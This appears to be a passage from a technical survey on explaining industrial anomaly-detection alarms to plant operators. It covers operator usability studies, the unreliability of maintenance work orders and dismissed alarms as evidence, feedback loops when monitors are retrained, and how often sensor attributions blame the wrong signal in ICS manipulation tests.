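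The first took place at a two-day innovation fair that the utility held at its training centre. The researchers demonstrated VIPER on a laptop for two to five minutes, then asked visitors up to four questions. Between 14 and 24 people answered each question, and at least three were control-room operators. When asked what was missing, they most often said "nothing", and when asked what was unnecessary, 17 of 22 replies named nothing. Three people wanted to see normal minimum and maximum values beside the current ones, and two wanted an estimate of the time to failure. Nobody at the fair used the software themselves, so they may have missed problems that would appear in real work.

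The second study was longer but smaller. Seven people with some experience of nuclear maintenance took part remotely, for 30 to 60 minutes each. A researcher operated VIPER while the participants said what to click. The participants spent ten minutes thinking aloud before anyone explained the screen, then went through a fouling scenario, answered questions about the design and filled in questionnaires.

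Five of the seven participants found the diagnostic information clear, and two found it too complex. The checkboxes for choosing signals confused most participants. Six could correctly state the model's current diagnosis. Two remarked that the combined diagnosis didn't stand out from those of the individual models, which could cause real trouble when the models disagree.

Most participants said they used the attribution to verify the diagnosis, which Walker and colleagues take as a sign that people use the display as intended. But in the fouling case that the vote missed, participants could easily have checked the attribution and still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

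On NASA's Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire scored here from 1 to 20, participants averaged 7.0 for mental demand, 5.3 for effort and 6.3 for frustration. On a similar questionnaire about situation awareness, they rated the information available to them 16 out of 20. They rated overall difficulty 2.7 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult). These scores are encouraging for a complicated screen, but the participants were directing a researcher through a prepared scenario and did not have to run a plant at the same time.

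The participants may not be typical of the industry either. Their average age was about 36, and they rated their own experience with technology at 6.2 out of 7. In slides on VIPER, Idaho National Laboratory (2024) uses the term "new generation engineers" for a group with similar reactions, including the complaint about checkboxes. Engineers who have spent decades with older control rooms might find the screen harder to use.

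An earlier survey, at a nuclear conference in 2023, used a reduced version of the software. Walker and colleagues concluded that people would probably be comfortable acting on a recommendation without knowing how the algorithm worked, as long as they had enough information to trust it. Whether this willingness to rely on the software is good depends on how often the software is right. Idaho National Laboratory's list of the data sets in a reduced version of VIPER includes a high-confidence fault, a medium-confidence fault and a healthy pump, but no wrong diagnosis.

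The VIPER studies measured opinions, usability and workload. None reports showing reviewers an explanation that the researchers knew was wrong, or counting how often reviewers decided correctly. The researchers could have used the fouling case that the vote got wrong for a harder test.

Some people at the fair suggested a different order, in which users reach their own conclusion before seeing the model's diagnosis. Walker and colleagues propose an experiment like this, on the theory that trust will grow as the two answers match. This order would protect the reviewer's independent judgement, and a plant could use it for any alarm that leaves enough time. But matching answers aren't enough to show that the trust is deserved, because the same faulty thermometer can mislead both the reviewer and the model. The experiment would also need to compare their answers with the true one.

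### A Korean display built around three questions

In *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, Cho and Lee (2026) used the operator's reasoning to decide what the screen should show. Their display is for a nuclear control room during an abnormal event, when operators have to choose the right procedure from a large set. A wrong or late choice can turn the event into an emergency.

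In the slides for their talk, Cho and Lee set out three questions, each with its own type of algorithm. Signal validation checks whether operators can trust the symptoms they observe, diagnosis identifies the most likely abnormal state, and a forecast of how the plant will change shows how urgent the situation is. A careful review also starts by checking the symptoms.

The screen uses a different order. The operator first sees the most likely diagnosis in a yellow panel, and can click on it to see alternatives with their confidence levels. The screen then shows the time left before a trip, with a colour for the level of risk. Next, a plant diagram uses red, orange and yellow to mark the systems that contributed most to the diagnosis. The last panel, for verification, displays signal problems only if the software has found any.

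The question of whether to trust the symptoms therefore comes first in the slides but last on the screen. This may be deliberate, since operators under pressure need a quick answer and a screen full of healthy sensors would distract them. But an operator who has already seen a named diagnosis may not look for reasons to doubt it. An empty space could also mean either that the sensors are fine or that the software missed a bad one. A small permanent note of which sensors passed the check would remove some of that ambiguity.

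Showing the urgency early is easier to defend, because the time left determines how many other checks an operator can make. This is useful even to an operator who doubts the diagnosis. VIPER's users asked for something similar, a time to failure.

The verification panel also has a table showing which of the procedure's entry conditions the plant currently meets. This is probably the best check on the screen, because the conditions come from written procedures rather than the model. If the diagnosis is a particular leak but the plant meets few of the conditions for it, the operator has a specific reason to consider other diagnoses. But the table relies on plant sensors, so it can't replace the signal check.

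An earlier design from the same university goes further and edits the attribution before the operator sees it. Shin, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Concept of understandable diagnostic cause visualization with explainable AI and multilevel flow modeling*, use a model of how water, steam and energy flow through the plant. For each diagnosis, the model gives the chains of components that the event could affect. The software adds up the attribution scores along each chain and displays only the chain with the highest total.

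In a simulated steam generator tube leak, the essential service water system was among the three highest-scoring systems. It had no clear physical connection to the leak, so the filter removed it. The operator's map highlighted the steam generator, a feedwater heater and the pressurizer instead.

The filtered map is much easier to read, but it hides information that a reviewer may need. A high score for an unrelated system may mean the model is relying on something odd, which an engineer would want to know. The filter also assumes the diagnosis is correct. If the diagnosis is wrong, the software keeps the contributions that fit it and hides those that might have exposed the mistake. Shin and colleagues had little chance to see this happen, because their model was right more than 99.9% of the time on new simulated data covering 15 types of event.

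Neither Korean paper reports a test with operators. Cho and Lee plan to connect their display to a plant simulator and measure operators' situational awareness, response time and diagnostic accuracy. Adding a few scenarios with a failed sensor would show whether it matters that the signal check comes last.

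## Can maintenance records show whether an alarm and its explanation were right?

Maintenance records can only partly show whether an alarm and its explanation were right. A work order is often the only account of what a crew found after an alarm, so plants and researchers use it to decide whether the alarm was right. This works fairly well when someone investigated the alarm properly, but it doesn't work for alarms that reviewers dismissed. Many work orders are also too vague to help in judging an explanation.

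Analysts usually check an alarm by looking for work orders on the same equipment in, for example, the two weeks after it. The alarm counts as true if the crew reported a fault, and as false if the crew found nothing or there is no work order. To judge the explanation, analysts compare the part the crew repaired with the sensors that the explanation ranks highest.

This method would give a wrong answer for the pump with the blocked cooling line. The work order records a hot bearing and its replacement, so the analyst would correctly mark the alarm as true but wrongly mark the ranking as correct. When the new bearing heats up, the crew may open a second work order. Unless someone connects the two, the ranking will appear to have been right twice.

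*Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) argues that plants already keep maintenance records for other reasons, so using them to label past failures costs almost nothing extra. Researchers also use these records to test monitors. *CARE to Compare* (2024), a collection of wind turbine data, takes its fault labels from operators' feedback, service reports and fault logbooks. At one wind farm, the logbook gives only a start time for each fault, which may differ from the true start.

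### What goes wrong in a work order

Wind farms provide some of the best figures on missing entries. Malyi, Shek and colleagues (2026), in *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework*, used a language model to sort 16,316 work orders from 280 turbines. Of these, 1,251 (7.7%) had no code for the system the crew had worked on, and the model could confidently supply one for only 496. For 3,441 work orders (21%), the model couldn't identify what had failed and how. All of these had a description, but some only repeated the alarm or contained phrases such as "work completed" or "see details".

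The 21% figure is probably too high. Malyi read a sample of 169 of these records and agreed with the model that they were too vague to use in only 47% of cases. At that rate, about 10% of the whole archive was too vague. However, Malyi also rejected 12% of the specific failures the model named.

Entries can also be wrong. The model changed the maintenance type on 24.5% of the records, for example from corrective work to inspection. Malyi approved 65% of a sample of changes from one named type to another, and 18% of changes to "other". Applying those rates to the archive suggests that about 15% of the work orders had a type that didn't fit their text. Some of these mismatches are disagreements about definitions, because the study used six types and the original records only two. But an analyst who counts every "corrective" work order as a fault would still be counting some routine servicing.

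Maintenance records can make correct alarms look false if the field for marking failures is rarely used. In *Best Practices Framework for Improving Maintenance Data Quality*, Lukens, Naik and colleagues describe a company whose records marked only 2 of about 8,000 repairs as failures. Based on that field, its pumps ran for an average of 48,000 months (4,000 years) between failures. When a classifier used the written descriptions instead, the average fell to 15 months. Anyone who checked alarms against the field would have concluded that nearly all of them were false. Lukens and colleagues anonymised the case and present it as an illustration, so its figures shouldn't be taken as typical.

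Technicians have understandable reasons for not filling in such fields. Sexton, Hodkiewicz and Brundage, in *Categorization Errors for Data Entry in Maintenance Work-Orders*, break the task of filling in a work order into steps and look for likely mistakes. A technician who is short of time and finds nothing that quite fits in a long drop-down menu may pick "misc" or "other" and type the details by hand. Those details may be excellent, but a program that reads only the codes will miss them. Hodkiewicz and Ho (2016), in *Cleaning historical maintenance work order data for reliability analysis*, often found missing or incorrect failure modes and actions in records for heavy mobile equipment. They could make the records usable with the free text and some knowledge of how each site did its maintenance.

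Recorded dates are also unreliable. Conte, Bolland and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Data Quality on Maintenance Work Order Analysis*, studied 21,107 work orders for heating and ventilation in laboratories and offices. People opened the orders throughout the working week but closed 93% of them on Fridays, presumably because staff did the week's paperwork all at once. The recorded dates gave a median job length of 14 days. After adjusting for the habit of closing orders on Fridays, the researchers estimated a median of 9 or 10 days.

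Matching alarms to repairs by the date a work order was closed can easily produce false matches. If a crew repairs a pump on Monday, an unrelated alarm goes off on Wednesday and someone closes the work order on Friday, the repair looks like a response to the alarm. A wider time window catches more real matches but also more of these coincidences.

Missing records distort maintenance statistics most when some kinds of jobs are more likely to go unrecorded than others. Conte and colleagues simulated this by deleting work orders. Random deletions hardly changed the average job length or cost, but both changed considerably when the rarest kinds of work were deleted first. They assumed, plausibly but without measuring it, that technicians are less likely to complete the records for unusual jobs. If they are right, the records are least complete for rare faults, which a monitor has also had the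 least chance to learn.

Crews also replace parts before anyone has found the cause. This is often sensible, because it gets the machine running again sooner, but a replacement doesn't prove that the old part was faulty. In one of the wind turbine cases, an alarm and an improvement after the repair supported the diagnosis of a bad generator bearing, but not the particular type of metal fatigue that the language model had named, which someone could have confirmed only by examining the old bearing.

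*Plant Memory* (2026) describes a month of records from a rice-processing plant that mostly omitted the cause and the action taken. One elevator had three work orders, for a bearing, a sprocket and "general maintenance", and nothing linked them as one recurring problem. If a monitor had raised an alarm for each, an analyst could count three successes even if the first two repairs had missed the cause.

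"No fault found" is probably the hardest entry to interpret. Conte and colleagues reproduce a work order with the remark "Checked / No Problem Found". The alarm may have been false, or the fault may have disappeared before the crew arrived. Bobek, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2023) warn in *Why Industry 5.0 Needs XAI 2.0?* that an imprecise explanation may also lead the crew to leave the faulty part alone. The work order then makes a correct alarm look false, although the error was in the explanation's ranking.

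The wind turbine study gives a rough idea of how easily people or models can miss a fault in these records. Malyi checked 59 work orders classed as involving no failure, such as routine servicing, and rejected that classification for 19 of them. Some records of this kind mentioned leaks or corrosion alongside the routine work.

### The alarms that nobody inspected

Even perfect work orders would leave out the alarms that reviewers dismissed. Suppose a monitor raises 200 alarms in a year. Reviewers dismiss 80 and have crews inspect the other 120, where they find 90 faults. Based on the plant's records, the monitor's precision (the share of its alarms that are real) is 90/120, or 75%. If 8 of the dismissed alarms were also real, its precision across all 200 alarms would be 98/200, or 49%.

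| | Fault | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Dismissed | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| All alarms | 98 | 102 | 200 |

The monitor's true precision is 98/200, or 49%. Reviewers missed 8 of the 98 faults, about 8%, and none of the 8 appears in the records as a review error. If one of them breaks a machine, the breakdown will have a work order, but probably nobody will connect it to an alarm that a colleague dismissed weeks earlier.

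The 75% is correct for the monitor and the reviewers working together. A manager who credited it to the monitor alone might decide that review was unnecessary, and crews would then have to inspect all 200 alarms to find 98 faults. Unless it checks some of the dismissed alarms, the plant knows only that the monitor's precision is between 45%, if none of the 80 was real, and 85%, if all were.

Other fields have the same problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart disease, describes how doctors give only some patients a definitive test, which distorts estimates of diagnostic accuracy. This is called verification bias in medicine and selective labels in machine learning.

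Explanations make it harder to notice that maintenance records lack evidence about dismissed alarms. If an odd-looking ranking in an explanation persuades a reviewer to dismiss a real alarm, no crew goes out and the plant never learns that the ranking was misleading. The plant can mostly check only the explanations that persuaded someone to act.

The 8% also leaves out any faults that raised no alarm, like the diffuser faults at Salem, since nobody had an explanation to review.

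### How verdicts get back into the model

If developers retrain a monitor on reviewers' verdicts, mistakes in the records affect future alarms. In the simplest version, each "confirm" or "object" becomes a label, and the model learns to score similar readings higher or lower. But reviewers can't use such a label to show that the model was right for a bad reason. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) reviews methods that let people correct the explanation as well.

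One such method is for sensor data. Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Right on Time*, recorded an industrial press running at different speeds and trained models to recognise faulty production. Parts of the signal changed with the speed of the press, and models learned to rely on them. An expert can mark those parts as irrelevant, and the developers then retrain the model to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{D}\sum_{x}\sum_{t}\bigl(e_t(x)\,a_t(x)\bigr)^2 .$$

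The first term measures how wrong the model's answers are. In the second, $e_t(x)$ is the attribution at moment $t$ of recording $x$, and $a_t(x)$ is 1 where the expert marked the signal and 0 elsewhere. $D$ is the number of recordings, and $\lambda$ sets how much the expert's marks count. Training therefore penalizes the model for relying on anything the expert has marked. Kraus and colleagues report that this steered models away from the wrong reasons. The method can require fairly little work from the expert, because one set of marks may apply to many recordings. But the penalty acts on the attribution, so if the attribution isn't faithful, retraining may improve the explanation more than the model.

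*Interactive Explainable Anomaly Detection for Industrial Settings* (Gramelt, Höfer and Schmid, 2024) does something similar with photographs of welds. The reviewer corrects the verdict or redraws the defective area, and the software makes new training images from the correction. If the verdict was wrong, the reviewer also sees the most similar weld with the same label and the most similar one with the opposite label, in case the model has made a related mistake on either. *Increasing Performance And Sample Efficiency With Model-agnostic Interactive Feature Attributions* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023) lets the expert directly change each input's share of responsibility, for example by giving cooling flow more and bearing temperature less. This requires more from the expert than crossing out an irrelevant input, and the paper also examines how accurate the expert's shares have to be.

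Experts can also write rules to correct a model. Nikitin and Kaski (2022), in *Human-in-the-Loop Large-Scale Predictive Maintenance of Workstations*, asked maintenance engineers to write a rule whenever they found a wrong prediction about an office computer. The final score is a weighted average, $\alpha$ times the model's score plus $(1-\alpha)$ times the score from the rules. If the model gives 0.8, the rules give 0 and $\alpha$ is 0.6, the result is 0.48, which would cancel an alarm set to go off at 0.5. A bad rule is easy to find and delete. The system also checked its predictions against the errors and warnings that each computer logged later, so no engineer had to investigate the outcome, but many plant faults leave no such log.

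Wrong feedback can stop a monitor from raising real alarms. Suppose a pattern of readings has led to ten alarms, six of them real, and two reviewers each judged five, including three real ones. One reviewer is always right, while the other always objects, like the colleague the Boxberg operators worried about, and so labels all five alarms false. Only three of the ten alarms are then labeled real, which makes the pattern's apparent rate of real alarms 30% instead of 60%. If the retrained monitor raises an alarm only when that rate is above 50%, it will no longer raise one for this pattern.

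After that, the mistake is hard to undo, because nobody reviews an alarm that didn't go off and so no new label corrects the old ones. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) analyses this kind of loop for decisions such as loans, where the lender learns the outcome only for applicants the model approved and then trains the next model on them. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) simulated a related case, child-welfare screening, where outcomes are known only if someone chose to investigate. Every method that learned from those outcomes did worse than it did with complete data. Neither paper tested an industrial monitor, but a plant that retrains only on reviewed alarms has the same gap in its data.

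Correct alarms can teach the next model to miss failures, even when every reviewer is right. If a crew repairs a machine in time, the machine doesn't fail, and a developer who trains on failures may count the alarm as false. The next model then learns to treat the warning signs as harmless and raises no alarm until machines start failing again. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, show mathematically that repeated updates of this kind can make a model swing between two predictions or settle on predicting its own effect. The remedy is to train on what the crew found, which again depends on the work order recording it.

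Gramelt and colleagues cite the principle that feedback should be reversible because feedback can make a system worse. For a plant, this means keeping the old model and recording who gave each label, so that developers can remove one reviewer's labels and retrain.

### What better evidence costs

The most direct remedy for selective checking is to inspect a random sample of dismissed alarms. In the example above, the plant might inspect 20 of the 80. On average it would find 2 faults, and since each inspected alarm stands for 4 dismissed ones, it would estimate that 8 were real. *PinSieve* (2026), which describes a system for screening online content, uses this weighting to estimate its miss rate. Here the estimate is

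$$\frac{4 \times 2}{4 \times 2 + 90} = \frac{8}{98} \approx 8\% .$$

The sample adds 20 inspections to the original 120, or 17% more work, and finds a fault in about one inspection in ten. It is small enough to mislead, with a 9% chance of finding no faults. A plant can inspect a larger share of dismissals on critical equipment if it records each alarm's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. Reviewers shouldn't know in advance which dismissals will be inspected, because they may take more care over those.

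A second remedy is to have two people label each case independently. Their agreement is usually measured by kappa, which corrects for chance. If two engineers agree on 85 of 100 alarms and would have agreed on 50 by chance, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.7. *Agreement Behavior of Isolated Annotators for Maintenance Work-Order Data Mining*, by Hastings, Sexton and colleagues, reports a kappa of 0.66 among six experts who sorted words from excavator work orders into items, problems and solutions. Each expert labelled about 265 words in roughly half an hour. Deciding whether an alarm was real takes far longer than sorting a word and may well produce less agreement.

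Having two people label each alarm roughly doubles the labour, and someone has to settle the disagreements. It may be enough to do this for critical equipment and for alarms whose labels will be used in retraining. Hastings and colleagues suggest that letting people see each other's labels could improve agreement, but with alarms the second person might copy the first, and the second label would then no longer be an independent check. Two engineers can also agree and be wrong if both rely on a work order marked "bearing replaced". Seeded test cases with known answers avoid this problem.

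Coded findings are easier to count than free text, but people have to choose the codes and enter them. *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (2026) has 137 failure and maintenance codes for water-cooled chillers alone. A technician choosing from a list that long may well pick "other". A language model can add the codes later. Malyi and colleagues used one to code all 16,316 records for $369, in about seven hours of computing. But when Malyi checked 800 of the records, all four coded fields were acceptable in only 59%.

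Changing how people fill in the records takes longer. Lukens and colleagues recommend a data quality reviewer who looks for gaps each month and raises them with the people responsible. At the company in their example, the share of work orders that listed a cost rose from about 20% to over 90% within three years. A cost is easier to enter than a cause, so a plant might start with a short menu that asks whether the crew confirmed the cause, assumed it or found nothing. For the pump, an honest answer would have been "assumed", and the next reviewer would have known that nobody had checked the cooling line.

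## How often does an attribution blame the wrong sensor?

Since work orders often leave out the cause, researchers who want to count wrong attributions can create the fault. They change one signal, wait for the monitor to raise an alarm, and see where the attribution ranks the changed signal. In a 2024 test with 156 such changes, the attribution ranked the changed signal first for only 8% to 39% of the changes that a monitor detected, depending on the monitor.

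Part of the problem is arithmetic, and it appears even in a monitor with three sensors.

### How a faulty sensor raises the errors of healthy ones

Suppose a monitor has learned one rule about three sensors. If $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the deviations of their readings from the usual values, then in normal operation

$$x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3 = 0 .$$

When the readings break this rule, the monitor's expected values are the closest set of readings that satisfies it (the set with the smallest sum of squared differences). If sensor 1 fails and reads 9 units too high while the other two stay at their usual values, the readings are (9, 0, 0) relative to those usual values. The closest set that fits the rule is (8, −2, −2). The errors are 1, 2 and 2, and their squares are 1, 4 and 4, so the faulty sensor gets 1/9 of the blame, or 11%, and each healthy sensor gets 4/9, or 44%.

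The general formula for the errors is

$$e = v\,(v \cdot x), \qquad v = \left(\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right),$$

where $v \cdot x$ measures how badly the readings break the rule. The vector $v$ is called the residual direction. A fault of size $f$ in sensor 1 makes $v \cdot x$ equal to $f/3$, so the errors are $f(1/9, 2/9, 2/9)$. The same fault in sensor 2 makes it $2f/3$, and the errors are $f(2/9, 4/9, 4/9)$. They are twice as large but in the same proportion, so the shares are still 11%, 44% and 44%.

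The shares are the same whichever sensor fails and however large the fault is. A raw-error ranking from this monitor will never put sensor 1 first, even if every fault is in sensor 1.

Engineers call this effect smearing, and it is well known in monitors based on principal component analysis (PCA), a standard linear method that compresses the readings into a few numbers and expands them again. *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control*, a 2013 conference paper by Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues, traces smearing to this compression and expansion, which mixes faulty readings with healthy ones. An autoencoder works similarly, so it can smear errors too, although its shares needn't stay fixed as they do here.

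Smearing tends to be worse between sensors that normally move together. Such sensors are often on the same piece of equipment, so a ranking that names the wrong one may still send the crew to the right area. Smearing also depends on how many principal components the PCA model keeps, which the developer chooses, so two developers could get different rankings from the same plant data.

### What a better formula can fix

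Alcala and Qin, in *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring*, proposed a different way to divide the blame, first at a 2008 conference and then in a 2009 journal article. A sensor's reconstruction-based contribution is the amount by which the anomaly score would fall if someone could correct that sensor alone. For a score based on squared errors, it is

$$\mathrm{RBC}_i = \frac{e_i^2}{c_i},$$

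where $e_i$ is the sensor's error and $c_i$ is the fraction of a fault in that sensor that shows up in its own error. In the example, a fault of 9 in sensor 1 produces an error of only 1 there, so $c_1$ is 1/9. For the other two sensors the fraction is 4/9. The three contributions are 1 ÷ 1/9, 4 ÷ 4/9 and 4 ÷ 4/9, which all equal 9.

This three-way tie is correct because the monitor would show the same errors if sensor 1 read 9 units too high, or if either sensor 2 or sensor 3 read 4.5 units too high. The reviewer can't locate the fault from these errors and has to check all three sensors. The raw-error ranking hides the tie and points to two healthy sensors.

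A monitor with more information about the plant can break the tie. Suppose three readings normally rise and fall together in the proportion 6 : 3 : 2, and sensor 1 reads 49 units too high while the others are at their usual values. The closest fit to the pattern puts the three readings 36, 18 and 12 units above their usual values, which leaves errors of 13, −18 and −12. Sensor 1 accounts for about 27% of the total squared error and sensor 2 for about 51%, so raw error puts more blame on sensor 2. The reconstruction-based contributions are 637, 397 and 157, which correctly rank sensor 1 first.

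Alcala and Qin prove that their method never ranks the faulty sensor below a healthy one, as long as only one sensor is faulty and the others are at their usual values. Correcting the faulty sensor removes the whole score, and no other correction can remove more. Ranking sensors by raw error carries no such guarantee, however large the fault.

Real readings also vary for ordinary reasons, so Alcala and Qin simulated 2,000 faults of random size in a process with six sensors. Among the faults that the squared-error score detected, raw error identified the right sensor in 78.3% of cases and their method did so in 90.9%. The conditions were favourable because the process was linear and only one sensor failed at a time.

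The advantage disappears when two sensors fail together. In a similar simulation by Van den Kerkhof and colleagues, raw error found the right pair in at most 7% of cases. Reconstruction-based contributions, the best method for single faults, did worse than ranking the sensors by how far each one's reading was from its usual value. The researchers therefore recommend using the combined model to detect a fault and then judging each sensor separately, unless engineers can give the model's components a clear physical meaning.

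Another option is to give each contribution its own limit, because some are larger than others even when nothing is wrong. *Statistical Process Monitoring of Functional Linear Models* (2026) still does this for the components of a fitted model. But Alcala and Qin warn that such limits can't identify the faulty sensor, because smearing can push a healthy sensor's contribution over its limit too.

Judging sensors separately also has a weakness that these simulations don't show. In a working plant, controllers respond to bad readings, so a disturbance can spread through the plant itself as well as through the model's arithmetic. If a tank's level sensor reads too high, a controller may close the inlet valve, and the flow really falls. The flow sensor is healthy and its reading is correct, but that reading is now abnormal too.

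### A test with 156 manipulations

The best measurements of both effects together come from security research. Fung, Zeng and Bauer, in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, wanted to know whether an attribution could identify the sensor or actuator that an attacker had manipulated. (ICS stands for industrial control systems, and an actuator is a device such as a pump or valve that acts on the process.)

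Their 156 manipulations came from three sources. The SWaT water-treatment testbed provided 43, and WADI, a related testbed for water distribution, provided 24. Staff at both testbeds replaced real values with false ones and recorded how the physical system responded. The researchers made the other 89 with a simulator of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant. Each was a 40-hour simulation in which they set a signal 2, 3 or 5 standard deviations away from its average.

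The researchers tested five monitors. AR predicts each signal from its own recent values, and PASAD measures how far each signal's recent pattern has moved from normal. The other three, CNN, GRU and LSTM, are neural networks that predict all the signals together from the previous 50 time steps. The researchers ranked the signals by raw error when each monitor first detected a manipulation.

| Monitor | Manipulations detected | Right signal ranked first | In the top five | In the top ten | AvgRank |
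|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% | 0.383 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% | 0.304 |
| CNN | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% | 0.171 |

For every monitor, at least a quarter of the manipulated signals were outside the top ten. Fung and colleagues describe a seemingly much better earlier result, from a study by Kravchik and Shabtai that evaluated only ten of the 32 SWaT attacks. It located eight of the ten from just a few of the highest errors.

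After checking the top five signals without success, a reviewer would probably do better to look at other evidence, such as the operations log, than to continue down the ranking. In the table, the right signal for the GRU was in the top five for 54 manipulations and in sixth to tenth place for only 8 of the remaining 32. The next five checks would therefore have had a 25% chance of finding it. The figure is about the same for the other two neural networks.

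AvgRank, the researchers' own measure, is the manipulated signal's rank divided by the number of signals, averaged over all detected manipulations. In a plant with 50 signals, an AvgRank of 0.141 means about seventh place on average, and 0.187 means about ninth. A random order would score about 0.5.

However, an average doesn't show how much the ranks vary. The CNN ranked the right signal first more often than the GRU did but had a worse AvgRank, so it must have ranked the right signal much lower in some other cases. The monitors also detected different sets of manipulations, and a monitor that detects only the obvious ones may score better at locating the manipulated signal.

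AR and PASAD had the worst rankings even though they examine each signal separately and so avoid smearing inside the model. Fung and colleagues think this separation is the likely reason. When other equipment responds to a manipulation, the response looks abnormal too, because these monitors can't account for how the signals are related. This seriously limits the advice to judge each sensor separately, which works best when a sensor breaks and nothing else in the plant reacts.

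### Do more sophisticated methods help?

Fung and colleagues also adapted eight attribution methods from other fields, including SHAP and LIME. For a first test under ideal conditions, they took a stretch of normal data, treated the model's prediction as perfectly correct, and changed one input by two standard deviations, so that this change was the only source of error. The three best methods were SHAP, the saliency map (a gradient method) and LEMNA, which resembles LIME but fits a more flexible formula. With the CNN on SWaT, the changed signal ranked about 16th on average under raw error, third under SHAP and the saliency map, and fourth under LEMNA.

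This advantage didn't carry over to the manipulations. At the moment of detection, all three methods had a worse AvgRank than raw error with every neural network. With the CNN, for example, SHAP scored 0.224, LEMNA 0.246 and the saliency map 0.257, compared with 0.187 for raw error. A method that is good at finding what changed a model's output in a clean test can still be poor at finding the cause of an alarm.

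Timing seems to be the main reason attributions blame the wrong sensor. If an alarm goes off ten steps after a manipulation begins, 40 of the 50 steps the model uses still show normal operation. If it goes off several minutes later, the rest of the plant has had time to react. In one SWaT attack, the staff set a chemical sensor to a false value, which shut down a filtration stage. The sensor's own error was too small to set off the GRU's alarm, which came more than 100 seconds later, once many other readings had changed in response.

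Fung and colleagues measured the effect of timing by repeating the attributions with data that started exactly when each manipulation began. LEMNA improved the most. Its AvgRank fell from 0.246 to 0.112 with the CNN, from 0.242 to 0.083 with the GRU, and from 0.236 to 0.107 with the LSTM. It was now better than raw error, whose AvgRank was between 0.146 and 0.177 at this timing.

When an alarm goes off in a real plant, nobody knows when the manipulation began, but a reviewer can often estimate the start time from the trends and rerun the attribution on stored data. Fung and colleagues recommend this later analysis. It could also help after an incident that raised no alarm, since LEMNA located the manipulations that the CNN had missed about as well as those it had detected. Raw error was about twice as bad on the missed manipulations as on the detected ones.

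Early alarms give a plant the most time to act, but their rankings tend to be the least accurate. The CNN detected 52 of its 103 manipulations within the first 50 steps, and when the researchers left these out, the AvgRank for raw error improved from 0.187 to 0.121. An operator can still use an early alarm to make the equipment safe, but a planner choosing which part to replace should wait for a later ranking.

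### On-off equipment, small changes and several causes

Even with the right timing, the methods did poorly on actuators that can only be on or off. With the CNN, LEMNA's AvgRank was 0.034 for actuators with a continuous range, 0.085 for sensors and 0.291 for on-off actuators. In a plant with 50 signals, those scores would place a continuous actuator about second and an on-off actuator about 15th. Raw error scored 0.330 for on-off actuators and was nearly as bad for continuous ones, at 0.306.

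Fung and colleagues suggest that the methods fail because they treat on and off as points on a continuous scale. Gradient methods, for example, rely on slight changes, but a pump that is either on or off can't change slightly. This weakness also matters outside security, because pumps that fail to start and valves that stick are ordinary faults.

Small manipulations were harder to locate than large ones under every method. That limits the value of a good average score, since a reviewer can often spot a very large change on the trend without any attribution. Attacks on several signals were also harder to locate. LEMNA's AvgRank with the CNN was 0.070 for attacks on one signal and 0.252 for attacks on more than one. This difference fits the results for simulated double faults.

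### Combining several attributions

Raw error worked best for sensors and soon after the alarm, while the other methods worked best for continuous actuators and with well-timed data. Fung and colleagues therefore combined them. They put the raw-error, saliency-map and LEMNA scores on a common scale and added them up, with extra weight on the last two for actuators:

$$s = \begin{cases} s_{\text{raw}} + s_{\text{saliency}} + s_{\text{LEMNA}} & \text{for a sensor} \\ s_{\text{raw}} + \beta\,(s_{\text{saliency}} + s_{\text{LEMNA}}) & \text{for an actuator.} \end{cases}$$

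For example, a sensor with scores of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 has a total of 0.7. A valve with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 would have a plain sum of 0.5, but setting $\beta$ to 2.5 raises its total to 1.1, which ranks it above the sensor.

The combination had a better AvgRank than any single method at most of the times tested, even when the start of the manipulation was unknown. It did best with $\beta$ at 2.5 and data from 25 to 50 seconds after detection, so even a short wait is worthwhile.

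According to the researchers' notes on their survey, a list of the top ten signals by raw error for the LSTM on SWaT left out the right one roughly 40% of the time, and the best combined list left it out roughly 20% of the time. For lists of five, the figures were about 50% and 30%.

The researchers picked the best value of $\beta$ using the same manipulations they used to measure the result, so a new plant may see a smaller gain. A value of 2.5 also gives actuators a total weight of 6, compared with 3 for sensors. This moves actuators up the list whether or not they are at fault, so 2.5 would be a poor choice for a plant where most problems are faulty sensors. A reviewer who sees only the combined score also can't tell whether the methods disagreed.

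### How useful is an imperfect ranking?

A ranking can save time even if it doesn't put the manipulated signal first, so Fung and colleagues asked seven practitioners how much error they would accept. The researchers showed them a sample ranking from a SWaT attack, then described lists of different lengths that omitted the manipulated signal at different rates. Participants rated each list from 1, "not at all useful", to 5, "extremely useful". The table gives the average ratings, with the share of attacks in which the list would omit the manipulated signal in brackets.

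| Signals shown | High error rate | Medium error rate | Low error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 (70%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |
| All 34 | – | – | 2.43 (0%) |

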